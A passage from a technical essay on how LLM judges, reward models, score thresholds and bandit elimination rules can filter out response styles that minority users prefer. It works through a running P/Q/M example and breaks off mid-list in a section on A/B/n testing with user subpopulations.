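Formatting can have an even larger effect on the score. Many pipelines use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead of training a reward model. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five such judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content. One answer in each pair used markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text), and the other was plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie.

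The table shows the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means markdown won every time.

| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Factual questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
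| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.45 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may behave differently. Some of the preference may also be due to better readability, since it was mostly stronger for mathematics and factual questions, where headings and lists can help a reader, than for creative writing, where they usually don't.

To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges picked it for 73–97% of the same pairs. With only 60 human choices, the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 70%, so the gap is convincing for the judge at 97% but doubtful for the one at 73%. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance, so it may be that neither version was generally better.

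A consistent judge does the most damage to a style when people are divided, as Arena's voters were over tables. A judge that nearly always chooses the formatted answer nearly eliminates plain prose, even if users only slightly prefer formatting. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced but did not eliminate their preference, which fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

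A team might hope to avoid such problems by choosing a reward model that ranks highly on a standard benchmark. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tests this approach on 27 models: 16 dedicated reward models and 11 preference-tuned language models that can also score answers. The tests cover safety, moral judgement and social stereotypes, but not tone or dialect. They still indicate how well a benchmark rank predicts what a reward model favours.

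Among the 24 models with published RewardBench results, those with higher benchmark scores were also more accurate on safety and moral questions (a rank correlation of 0.80) and tended to avoid racial stereotypes more often (0.56). Benchmark scores had no significant relationship with avoiding gender stereotypes, and 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured the gender-stereotypical sentence.

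Skywork-8B, a highly ranked reward model, scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher in 36% of gender pairs and 60% of religion pairs. These opposite tendencies nearly cancelled out, so its overall figure of 49% looked neutral. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, another reward model, InternLM2-7B, went from avoiding stereotypes on average to mildly favouring them. A team that wants to know how its reward model scores M therefore has to test M separately, with the prompt format its pipeline will use.

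### Cutting at a fixed score

Many pipelines turn scores into decisions with a threshold, as *RubricHub* does. Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models*, describe one in enough detail to show where style enters. They trained models that answer questions about images, using a panel of three models of similar ability that generate and grade one another's answers:

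1. Each model writes 15 answers to a question about an image, which gives 45 candidates.
2. Each model grades every candidate from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity.
3. The pipeline adds a grader's five marks, divides the total by 25, and averages the result over the three graders.
4. An answer can serve as a preferred example only if its average is at least 0.85.
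5. For each question, the pipeline pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and the models train on these pairs.

After three rounds, the models' average score on 15 benchmarks rose from about 48% to 57%. The benchmarks mostly test whether answers are correct, and by that standard the filter worked well. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure changes in response style.

Two of the five marks, verbosity and complexity, are largely about style. Suppose all three graders give a short, plain answer full marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but 3 out of 5 for verbosity and for complexity. The total is 21 out of 25, or 0.84, and the answer fails. With one more mark for complexity, it would score 0.88 and pass. A correct and helpful answer can therefore fail on style alone. If it also scores lowest for its question, it becomes the rejected example, and training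 pushes the models away from it.

A fixed cut can also turn a small difference in average score into a large difference in survival rate. Suppose a pool contains 500 answers in style P and 500 in style M. Scores in each style follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, with means of 0.75 for P and 0.70 for M.

| Cut-off | P answers kept | M answers kept | M's share of the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
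| None | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 79 | 33 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 11 | 3 | 21% |

A small bias in the scores matters more as the cut-off rises. A team that raises its cut-off to improve quality may lose more of M even if the reward model stays the same. It could instead keep the best tenth of the answers in each style, which would preserve M's share while still removing poor answers. The team would have to know each answer's style and accept that some of the M answers it keeps will score lower than P answers it drops.

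### Keeping candidates with similar scores

A reward model can also hold quality roughly constant while another method selects for variety. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) did this to build a data set about the preferences of 50 famous people. They wanted the candidate responses in each set to differ in ways that these people might disagree about, but found that ordinary sampling hardly changed the content of the answers.

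Tang and colleagues had a model list different angles from which a user might want a question answered, such as a liberal and a conservative one, and write 50 answers from those angles. A general-purpose reward model scored all 50. The researchers sorted the answers by score and kept the 20 consecutive answers with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest scores. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped similar answers into four clusters, and took the most distinctive answer from each. GPT-4 predicted which of the four each famous person would prefer.

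An answer here only has to score about the same as 19 others, rather than beat a fixed threshold, so M could survive even if its answers scored slightly below P's. The clustering step then favours M for being different, whereas a threshold pipeline that keeps only the top scorer doesn't take difference into account.

This design also has weaknesses. The 20 answers with the closest scores may not be good, so a team would probably want a minimum standard too. Answers in a style that the reward model scores very low may be too far from the rest to be among the 20. Tang and colleagues used the reward model FsfairX, one of the 17 that Mire and colleagues tested. In those tests, FsfairX scored machine-translated African American Language well below the mainstream version, so an answer in that dialect might not reach the clustering step. Clustering by meaning may also group a blunt answer with a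 gentle one if they give the same advice, and then only one of them is kept.

Tang and colleagues used the method to build a data set but did not compare it with a threshold. The method is a plausible way to keep more styles, but it still needs a test that counts how many survive.

### Training a reward model for a minority

These pipelines all depend on a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons. A team could instead train one for the minority, but the minority supplies few comparisons, and many of them express tastes that everyone shares. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak, et al., 2026) introduces SCPO, a method meant to make better use of those comparisons. It starts from a general reward model, called the global model, and puts the most emphasis on comparisons where the minority mildly disagrees with that model.

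In each comparison, a member of the minority preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻. The global model gives these answers the rewards r(y⁺) and r(y⁻). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the global model's implied chance that y⁺ is the better answer is

p = e^r(y⁺) / (e^r(y⁺) + e^r(y⁻)).

The first step is a filter that keeps a comparison only if p is below a threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, it keeps exactly those comparisons in which the global model favours the answer that the person rejected. The second step gives each remaining comparison a weight in training:

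W = min(e^((r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))/β), 1).

The constant β controls how quickly the weight falls as disagreement grows. When β is 1 and p is below 0.5, the weight equals p/(1 − p). A mild disagreement with p = 0.4 gets a weight of 0.67, and a strong one with p = 0.15 gets 0.18.

Oh and colleagues trust strong disagreements less because some may be mistakes and others may reflect extreme views that they do not want the model to absorb. Their examples of the most extreme answers include one that breaks off into computer code and another that rambles in crude language. But the formula uses only the size of the disagreement, so it treats a strong, genuine difference in taste like an error.

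In the running example, this works against M. Suppose the global model gives M a 15% chance of beating P, because nearly all majority users prefer P, and gives Q a 40% chance of beating P. A minority user's choice of M over P then gets a weight of 0.18, while a choice of Q over P gets 0.67, although minority users like Q only slightly more than P. The new reward model would learn more from the minority's weak preference for Q than from its strong preference for M.

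Oh and colleagues tested the method on PRISM comparisons from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and trained a separate reward model for each country. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they treated as the majority. The table gives average accuracy over the seven countries, with a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the starting point. The last column covers only the comparisons the global model gets wrong, which are the best available indication of a country's distinctive tastes.

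| Training | All of the country's comparisons | Comparisons the global model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All comparisons, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Disagreements only, equal weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| All comparisons, SCPO weights | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Disagreements only, SCPO weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Disagreements and weak agreements, SCPO weights (tuned version) | 63.4% | 28.7% |

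Training only on cases where the country's raters contradicted the global model, with equal weights, produced a model that was worse than guessing overall. It apparently learned to contradict the global model too often. Using unequal weights corrected most of this.

The tuned version had the highest overall accuracy, but it beat ordinary training by only 1.3 points and was hardly better at predicting distinctive choices. The untuned version in the row above looks more useful for a team that wants to preserve minority styles. It predicted 40.6% of distinctive choices, against 27.4% for ordinary training, while using only about 40% of the data and losing no overall accuracy. Oh and colleagues do not count this as a clear advantage, because they regard a high score on distinctive choices as a possible sign of bias. The accuracy figures cannot show whether it is, because that depends on what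 the disagreements contain.

Average accuracy was 63.7% when the researchers used the global model to choose which comparisons to discard, compared with 60.3% when they discarded the same number at random and kept the weights. But the benefit did not carry over to Tülu 3, a larger and more recent reward model. Ordinary training reached 62.9% on that model, the weights alone reached 63.0%, and the full method did slightly worse than either, even after tuning.

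A second test looks more favourable. Oh and colleagues compared the reward models' scores for survey answers with the answers people in each country gave. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, similarity rose from 83.0 for the global model to 89.7 for SCPO. However, the test covered only four countries, all chosen from those where SCPO had already done best, and similarity fell slightly in one of them, Australia.

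The method also requires the team to know which group each rater belongs to. Oh and colleagues grouped raters by country, and warn that national averages can hide minorities within a country. The comparisons were in English, even for Chile, Mexico and Israel, so they may not reflect what people there prefer in Spanish or Hebrew.

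## Dropping styles as ratings arrive

A style that passes the reward model's filter still needs good ratings from users, and elimination rules can drop it while ratings are still arriving.

*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of rule. A fixed-confidence rule collects ratings until it can pick a winner within a tolerated error rate. A fixed-budget rule collects a set number of ratings and then picks the likeliest winner. Successive elimination is the standard example of the first kind, and sequential halving is a standard example of the second. Both are designed to find the style with the highest average rating across everyone who rates, so with enough ratings both will drop M.

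### Successive elimination

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) introduced this rule in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. Applied to response styles, it works as follows:

1. Collect one new rating for every style still in the running.
2. Compute each style's average rating so far, and a margin of error around it.
3. Drop every style whose average is at least two margins below the highest average.
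4. Repeat until one style remains.

The margin, or confidence radius, comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent ratings between 0 and 1, the chance that their average misses the true mean by r or more is at most 2e^(−2nr²). Setting this equal to a tolerated error rate δ and solving for r gives

r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.136 after 100 ratings and 0.068 after 400, so halving it takes four times as many ratings.

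This radius is valid for one check at a sample size chosen beforehand. Successive elimination checks after every round, and each check adds another chance of error. With unlimited checks, any style's running average would eventually fall outside its 95% margin, however good the style. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore use a wider radius, √(ln(ckn²/δ) / n), where k is the number of styles and c is a constant above 4. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule never drops the style with the highest expected reward and eventually drops all the others.

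The expected reward here is the mean over the raters, so if they are a random sample of users, a run that drops M has worked as the theorem guarantees. A stricter δ would only delay the drop.

### How many ratings the example needs

A team that has decided to keep each group's favourite style must establish that M is the minority's favourite before the pooled average rules M out. The table shows how many ratings per style each comparison needs if the observed averages equal the true ones. The last column uses Even-Dar and colleagues' radius with three styles and c = 5.

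| Comparison | True gap | Fixed 95% radius | Radius for repeated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M is worse than P, all users | 0.18 | 228 | about 2,650 |
| M is better than Q, minority users | 0.45 | 37 from the minority, or about 247 in all | 344 from the minority, or about 2,290 in all |
| Q is worse than P, all users | 0.0775 | 1,229 | about 16,800 |

In the first row, the averages of P and M differ by 0.18, so their margins separate when the radius falls to 0.09, which takes 228 ratings of each style. By then, about 34 of M's ratings will have come from minority users. To show that M beats Q among those users, the radius has to fall to 0.225, which takes 37 minority ratings. With the fixed radius, the service would typically be ready to drop M about three minority ratings before it had enough to show this.

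That falls just short, and the order reverses with the wider radius. The correction for repeated checks grows with the number of ratings, so it slows the pooled comparison more than the minority one. At a minority share of 15%, the two comparisons produce results at about the same time.

A smaller minority is much worse off. If it made up 5% of users, the pooled averages would be 0.685 for P and 0.425 for M, and the fixed radius would separate them after 110 ratings of each style. Only five or six of M's ratings would have come from the minority, and collecting 37 would take about 740 ratings of M. M would still be dropped under the wider radius, because the pooled result would take about 1,170 ratings and the minority result about 6,900. Shrinking the group both lowers M's pooled average and slows the collection of evidence in its favour.

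The cut can also come earlier by chance. At a single check after 100 ratings, when M has about 15 ratings from the minority, the probability that the fixed margins have already separated is roughly 9%. The risk is higher for a team that checks after every rating.

None of this helps a team that looks only at the pooled average. By the time successive elimination drops M at about 2,650 ratings, nearly 400 minority users will have rated it and about 90% of them will have approved, but the rule doesn't separate their ratings from the rest.

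### Sequential halving

Most teams have a budget rather than a target level of confidence. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) introduced sequential halving for this situation in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024), in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, write out its steps, which for k styles and a budget of T ratings are:

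1. Divide the budget equally among log₂ k rounds, rounding the number of rounds up.
2. In each round, divide that round's ratings equally among the surviving styles.
3. Keep the half with the highest averages and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until one style remains.

With eight styles and 240 ratings, there are three rounds of 80 ratings.

| Round | Styles | New ratings per style | Total per surviving style | Of these, from the minority (average) |
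|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 70 | 10.5 |

The first cut removes four styles after ten ratings each, so M again has a 20% chance of having no minority rater. M scores below P with probability 0.73 and ties with probability 0.13, so if a coin flip settles ties, M ranks below P about 79% of the time.

M can rank below P and still survive the first cut, because four styles go through. Whether it does depends on the other styles in the pool. If the five extra styles are all about as popular as Q, M survives only about 26% of the time, and this falls to 14% if none of its raters comes from the minority. In a pool of mostly poor styles, M would usually get through.

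Even if M's ratings were lucky, this budget would be too small to show that M is minority users' favourite style. That would take 37 ratings of M from minority users, but the 240 ratings include only about 36 from them, spread over eight styles. Changing the elimination rule would not solve this. The team would have to raise the budget, test fewer styles, or deliberately recruit minority raters.

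The formal guarantees for halving also concern the pooled mean, and they say little about budgets this small. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) proves that the chance of ending with an arm more than ε below the best is at most

3 log₂ k × exp(−(ε²/32) × T / (k log₂ k)).

For eight styles and ε = 0.18, this bound does not fall to 5% until the budget reaches about 123,000 ratings. At 240 ratings it is above 1, so the theorem provides no guarantee for a trial of that size. However, sequential halving usually does much better than its bound.

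Median elimination, an older halving rule also from Even-Dar and colleagues, drops the styles that score below the median after each round. The best style doesn't have to rank first, as long as one nearly as good stays in the upper half. To guarantee with 95% confidence a style within 0.18 of the best, the rule needs about 9,500 ratings of each style before the first cut. Sequential halving makes its first cut after ten ratings of each style because it has to fit a fixed budget.

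Ratings often arrive in batches, and batching can affect who rates which style. Koyamada and colleagues prove that one batched version makes exactly the same choices as the original if there are enough batches. For the trial above, 12 batches of 20 ratings would be enough. But this version collects all of a round's ratings for one style before moving to the next, so each batch in the first round would cover just two styles.

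The proof assumes that all ratings of a style are drawn from the same distribution. On a real service, the mix of users changes with the time of day, and M's first ten ratings could all come from an hour when few minority users were online. The paper also describes a version that spreads each batch over all the surviving styles. This would reduce the risk, but the version's choices may differ from the original's when a batch spans two rounds.

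### A system that eliminates response styles

Dai and colleagues presented MACO, a system that drops responses after each phase, at the AAAI conference in 2026. Each device is an agent with its own list of candidate responses, and a central server combines what the agents learn.

MACO represents the content and style of each response as a list of numbers called an embedding. It assumes that a user's rating of a response is the inner product of that embedding with a preference vector θ, plus noise. The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so a large positive entry in θ means the user likes whatever that entry measures. All the agents share one θ, which is unknown at the start.

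Each phase has five steps:

1. Every agent checks how well its surviving responses cover the possible directions in the embedding space, and reports the poorly covered ones to the server.
2. For each of these directions, the server picks the key term that matches it best, such as "humorous", and tells the agent how many times to ask the user about it.
3. The agent asks these questions, shows its surviving responses and records the ratings.
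4. The server pools the data from all agents and phases, estimates θ by linear regression and sends the estimate back.
5. Each agent drops every response whose predicted rating is more than 2^(1−p)/√N below its best one, where p is the phase and N is the number of agents.

The questions in step 2 fill gaps in the evidence. If an agent's surviving responses are all serious, the system can learn little from their ratings about whether the user likes jokes, so it asks. In the first phase, a direction counts as poorly covered if it has less than an equal share of the total coverage. In later phases, this threshold falls towards three-quarters of an equal share.

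The threshold in step 5 halves with each phase because the estimate of θ improves. It is also divided by the square root of the number of agents, because N agents supply about N times as much data. The first three thresholds are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with one agent, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 with four.

If the agents are one person's devices, a user who prefers M would keep it, because Dai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system never drops the best response on any device. The shared vector might still miss some of that user's tastes, since they may want short answers on a phone and long ones on a laptop.

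In the experiments, MACO did much better than the alternatives. On a data set of stylized responses, with four agents and Google's embeddings, its total regret was 39, against 238 for the next best method. But the researchers simulated the raters by building a preference vector from a style description and scoring each response by its similarity to that vector. The agents in each run shared one set of tastes, so the results do not show what happens when agents' tastes differ.

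The algorithm's rules suggest that pooling ratings can eliminate a style that minority users prefer, although no experiment has tested this. Suppose the agents are 20 different people, 17 from the majority and 3 from the minority, and treat P, Q and M as three separate directions in the embedding space. The regression estimates the pooled approval rates, which put M 0.18 below P. The threshold is 0.224 in the first phase and 0.112 in the second, so after the second phase every agent would drop M, including the three people who approve of it 90% of the time. A minority user with a single device would instead keep M and drop P and Q in the third phase.

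Adding people would make this happen sooner. With 31 or more people, the first threshold is below 0.18. The formula gives greater confidence for a larger N, which is right only when everyone shares one θ. The extra questions would not help either, because even if a minority user told the system directly that they like M, the server would average that answer with everyone else's.

Dai and colleagues suggest that larger numbers of agents could represent a platform that groups similar users to share learning, but they leave the grouping to future work. Under that design, whether a minority keeps its style depends on how users are grouped.

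Elimination can also use several rankings instead of one. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) adapts sequential halving to choose prompts for users with different priorities, expressed as weights on objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and cost. The algorithm keeps a list of options for each set of weights. After every round, it ranks each list separately and drops the worst half. It keeps testing an option as long as at least one list still includes it, and it finishes with a winner for each list.

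If the majority and the minority each had such a list, this rule could end with P on one and M on the other. Additional lists require no extra grading, because automatic scorers already grade every response on every objective. But someone must define the objectives and weights beforehand. If no objective captures what the minority likes about M, none of the lists will favour M.

### Why an unlucky start sticks

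Elimination also biases the data left for later analysis. In the halving trial with five extra styles as popular as Q, M's first ten ratings average 0.475 over many runs, which is its true value. In the runs where the first cut drops M, they average only about 0.41, and M's average stays there because it gets no more ratings. In the runs where M survives, they average about 0.65, and the next 20 ratings pull this down to about 0.53. Because later ratings dilute only the high early averages, M's average over all runs after two rounds is about 0.44.

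Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove a general version of this in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. Their theorem covers selection rules that meet two conditions. First, a higher average never makes the rule less likely to choose an arm. Second, when the rule does not choose an arm, that arm's results do not affect which other arm it chooses. Under such rules, every arm's expected average is at or below its true mean. The bias disappears only if the number of times the rule chooses an arm does not depend on that arm's results.

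Their smallest example needs only three ratings. A service collects one rating of P and one of M, and gives the third to whichever did better, or to P if they tie. M gets a second rating only if its first was good and P's was bad. If M's first rating was bad, its average stays at 0. If it was good and M gets another, the new rating can only lower the average or leave it unchanged. The expected error in M's average is

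−½ × m(1 − m)(1 − p),

where m and p are the true approval rates of M and P. With the pooled rates from the example, this is −0.043, so M's average comes out at 0.432 instead of 0.475. P's average is too low as well, by 0.054, so this kind of bias does not always hurt the weaker style more.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) reply in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that this result is incomplete, and call the earlier paper's title "misleading for practitioners". The earlier theorem applies when the arm and the time are both fixed in advance. In practice, teams often stop a trial when the results look good, then report the arm that did best. Shin and colleagues prove that both habits push averages upwards.

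Both effects can be large. If a team stops collecting ratings of M at the first approval, M's expected average is 0.67, well above its true rate of 0.475. If eight styles all have a true approval rate of 0.5775 and a team reports the highest average after ten ratings each, that average will be about 0.79. A single trial can therefore understate a dropped style and overstate the chosen one, so a team that compares the winner's final score with M's last recorded score will probably see too large a gap.

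The two papers are consistent. Shin and colleagues show that the bias in an arm's average equals minus the covariance between that average and the arm's number of ratings, divided by the expected number of ratings. The bias is negative if good results bring the arm more ratings, but it can be positive if they end the trial early. Elimination makes the bias negative for M, because a style that starts badly gets fewer ratings.

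*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, by Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), works out the size of the bias for rules that never eliminate anything. The best known of these, UCB1, always tries the arm with the highest value of

average + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of ratings so far and n is the number for that arm. The second term keeps growing for an arm that the rule neglects, so every arm eventually gets another chance.

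Under UCB1, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln T), where T is the total number of ratings. This is so slow that going from a thousand ratings to a million reduces the bias by only about 30%. The exception is a single best arm, which has much less bias. Bias matters most when several arms tie for best, because it is then nearly as large as the ordinary sampling error. For a clearly inferior arm, it is small compared with that error. M is clearly inferior on the pooled average, so under UCB1 its main problem would be having few ratings rather than biased ones.

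Wang and colleagues also find that rules with more exploration have less bias but more regret, because they give more trials to arms that look worse. Their approximation of how UCB1 divides its trials implies that, in the example, about 360 of 10,000 ratings of P, Q and M would go to M, and about 54 of those would come from minority users. That is more than the 37 needed, with the fixed radius, to show that minority users prefer M to Q. The service would get about 160 fewer approvals than if it showed everyone P, a loss equal to 1.6% of its answers. It would still have to record which group each rating came from, because UCB1 uses only the pooled average.

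Mistakes made by an elimination rule can also be hard to notice. In *Fixing the Loose Brake*, Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran successive elimination 1,000 times on three arms with true means of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. Some runs had not finished after 30,000 trials, and in each of these the algorithm had dropped the best arm. It was left comparing two equally good arms, which no amount of data could separate. The usual guarantee limits only the chance of stopping with the wrong answer, so it does not rule out a run that never stops.

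In that case, the endless trial was at least a sign that something had gone wrong. But if a service drops M by mistake, the trial continues with P and Q, which do differ, and ends normally with P as the winner.

One partial remedy is to stop testing a style without rejecting it. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) describes a variant of sequential halving in which an arm that loses a round gets no more trials but can still win at the end. A team could extend this idea by storing each dropped style's ratings by group and choosing a final style for each group from the full list. That would save M if the few minority users who rated it before the cut rated it highly, but it wouldn't help if none had rated it by then. In that case, the team would need more ratings from the minority, which some rules collect by reserving trials for each group.

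## Gathering enough evidence from small groups

Many bandit rules reserve trials for fairness, but they differ in whom they are fair to. A rule can guarantee M a share of the trials and still collect hardly any ratings from the people who like M.

### Fairness to styles or to users

*Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Russo and Vannella, 2024) guarantees each arm a minimum share of the trials. This makes most sense when the arms benefit from being selected, as job applicants do. A response style doesn't benefit from being shown, so a minimum share is useful only if it brings in ratings that the service needs.

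*Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2020) protects groups of arms. In its main example, a lender repeatedly picks one of several loan applicants, and men and women get either equal chances of selection or chances proportional to their numbers. The algorithm also estimates how much bias distorts one group's rewards and corrects for it. That could help with a reward model that underrates a dialect, if all the answers in that dialect form one group of arms. But the method assumes that the groups have the same average true reward. The majority's low ratings of M reflect a real preference, so treating them as bias would make M look more popular than it is.

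Other researchers compare how well an algorithm serves different groups of users while it learns. Their work is the closest to the problem of minority styles, but the two main papers assume that an arm has the same expected reward for every user and that groups differ in which arms they can use. Under these assumptions, a majority user's rating is as informative as a minority user's. With response styles, a thousand majority ratings of M would provide no information about how much minority users like it. The papers' warnings about how one group affects what the algorithm tries on another still apply, but their results on the benefits of pooling data apply only where groups share tastes.

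### How a majority can make a minority worse off

In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) ask whether extra data from a majority can harm a minority. They measure minority regret, the part of the total regret that falls on minority users, when an algorithm runs on everyone and when the same algorithm runs on the minority alone. The difference is the group externality, which is negative if the minority does worse with the majority present.

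In their example, an algorithm gives driving directions to people who all want to reach the same place. They can take either of two bridges, and the algorithm doesn't have enough data to determine which is faster.

- 95% of users are in the majority and can use only the top bridge.
- 4.75% are minority users who can use only the bottom bridge.
- 0.25% are minority users who can use either.

The algorithm has a real choice only for the last 0.25% of users, so all the regret falls on them. The better bridge has an expected reward of 1/2 and the other has 1/2 − 1/√T, where T is the number of users.

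The algorithm is LinUCB, which, like UCB1, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated reward. The bridges are so similar that the bonus determines which one the algorithm chooses. When the majority is present, the top bridge gets far more traffic, so the bottom bridge has the larger bonus and the algorithm sends users who can take either bridge there. If the top bridge is better, this is a mistake, and minority regret grows in proportion to √T. In the same case, when the algorithm serves the minority alone, most traffic uses the bottom bridge, so the top bridge has the larger bonus. The algorithm then correctly chooses the top bridge, and minority regret stays below a constant however large T is.

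If the bottom bridge is better, the results are reversed. Minority regret stays constant with the majority present and grows as √T without it.

A cleverer algorithm would not solve this. Suppose each bridge is equally likely to be the better one. The gap between them is so small that even T observations are not enough to tell reliably which is better, so any algorithm makes similar choices in both cases and is often wrong in at least one. Raghavan and colleagues prove that its expected minority regret is at least of order √T, so no algorithm can always come close to the better of LinUCB's two runs.

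The amounts are small, however. Of a million users, 2,500 have a choice, and each wrong choice reduces the reward by 0.001, so sending all 2,500 over the wrong bridge would lose 2.5 units of reward in total.

The problem almost disappears when the options' features vary enough. Raghavan and colleagues add a little random noise to every feature of every option, then analyse a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that currently looks best and updates its estimates in batches. Averaged over the possible preferences, its minority regret is within factors that grow logarithmically with T of the lowest that any algorithm could achieve, with or without the majority. The noise makes ordinary choices informative about every feature, so the algorithm learns about options it has not tried.

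This result does not protect M, because everyone in the model shares one preference vector, as in MACO. A designer could represent opposed tastes by adding features that combine a style with the user's group. But the proof would then require those features to vary randomly, and a person's group stays the same from one answer to the next.

### Who pays for exploration

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the bridge example "somewhat pathological" because the gap between the bridges shrinks as the number of users grows. If the gap stays fixed, the majority's presence can only help the minority in the long run. With the majority present, users without a choice keep testing both bridges without adding regret, so the algorithm eventually learns which is better and minority regret becomes negligible relative to log T. If the top bridge is worse, minority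 regret does not become negligible without the majority, because only minority users with a choice can test that bridge.

This reply is sound for an algorithm that keeps every option available. But a pipeline that drops styles after ten ratings makes its decisions in the early rounds, when Baek and Farias accept that harm can occur. Dropping a style makes that harm permanent.

They study how groups share the regret from exploration. Suppose group A can use arms 1 and 2, group B can use arms 1 and 3, and the expected rewards of the three arms are 0, 0.5 and 0.7. Between them, the groups have to try arm 1 often enough to establish that it is the worst. Each trial adds 0.5 to A's regret or 0.7 to B's, depending on which group runs it, so total regret is lowest if A does all the testing.

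Baek and Farias prove that under every algorithm with the lowest possible long-run regret, the group whose best arm is worst gains nothing from sharing data with the others. A standard UCB algorithm does this without being designed to. While nobody tries arm 1, its upper confidence bound slowly rises. It reaches arm 2's level first, so group A tries arm 1, and the new data push the bound down before it reaches arm 3's level. As a result, group B almost never has to test arm 1.

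Their remedy comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. A group's gain is the reduction in its regret compared with learning alone, and the rule chooses the division of exploration that maximizes

Σ log(gain of group g).

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a gain approaches zero, so the rule leaves no group with nothing if it can avoid doing so. Nash proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

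- No group could gain more without another gaining less.
- Groups in identical positions gain the same amount.
- Changing the scale on which a group's utility is expressed does not change the outcome.
- Removing possibilities that the rule would not have chosen does not change the outcome.

The algorithm that applies the rule, PF-UCB, has four steps:

1. Estimate every arm's reward, and calculate what share of each poor arm's trials each group should bear.
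2. List the arms that have the highest upper confidence bound for at least one group.
3. When a user arrives, try a listed arm if the user's group can use it and has not exceeded its share of that arm's trials.
4. Otherwise, give the user the arm with the highest estimated reward.

In a simulation of the example with 3,000 users, this raised total regret by 4.7%. Baek and Farias also calculated the effect on learning doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, using a model fitted to data on 5,700 patients. When total regret was minimized, three racial groups gained 23.7, 69.2 and 7.6. Under the bargaining rule they gained 25.6, 49.4 and 24.6, and their total fell by only 0.8%. The loss can be much larger: in one family of simulated problems, where a single group had access to every arm, the median loss was 33% of the total gain with three groups and 52% with 50 groups.

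In the P, Q and M example, the groups have little to bargain over, because majority ratings cannot replace minority ones. The rule would matter more if two small groups both liked M. A service that minimized total regret would then tend to run its tests on whichever group had the worse favourite.

### Guaranteeing a style some trials

The simplest practical rule is a minimum sampling rate. Russo and Vannella require each arm's expected share of the trials to be at least some chosen floor, and their algorithm then looks for the best arm as quickly as the floors allow:

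1. Estimate each arm's average from the ratings so far.
2. Calculate the division of trials that would identify the best arm soonest without breaking any floor.
3. Choose the next arm according to this division, with some trials at fixed rates so that every estimate keeps improving.
4. Stop when the evidence for the leading arm reaches the required confidence.

They also show that the floors lengthen the trial by at most a constant times the smaller of 1/(1 − s) and 1/(Km), where s is the sum of the floors, K is the number of arms and m is the smallest floor above zero.

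In the example, if ratings of all three styles are equally noisy, the fastest way to find the style with the highest average rating is to give P and Q about 48% of the ratings each and M about 5%. Guaranteeing M at least 20% of the ratings would make the trial about 19% longer, but the service would reach 37 minority ratings of M after about 1,230 ratings in total, compared with about 5,100 without the guarantee.

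That is a substantial gain with a modest downside, but the floor applies to styles, not raters, so 85% of M's extra ratings still come from the majority. The rule also selects the style with the highest average rating, so P wins when the trial ends, and M survives only if the team looks at the ratings by group.

### Splitting a test by user group

Websites often compare several versions of a page at once, which is called an A/B/n test. *A/B/n Testing with Control in the Presence of Subpopulations* (Russac, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2021) works out how much such a test gains from information about users' groups. The goal is to find every version that beats the current one. A version's quality is a weighted sum of its averages in each group, and the weights can differ from the groups' shares of users.

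There are four ways to run the test:

- Active: the team chooses both the version and the group that will see it.
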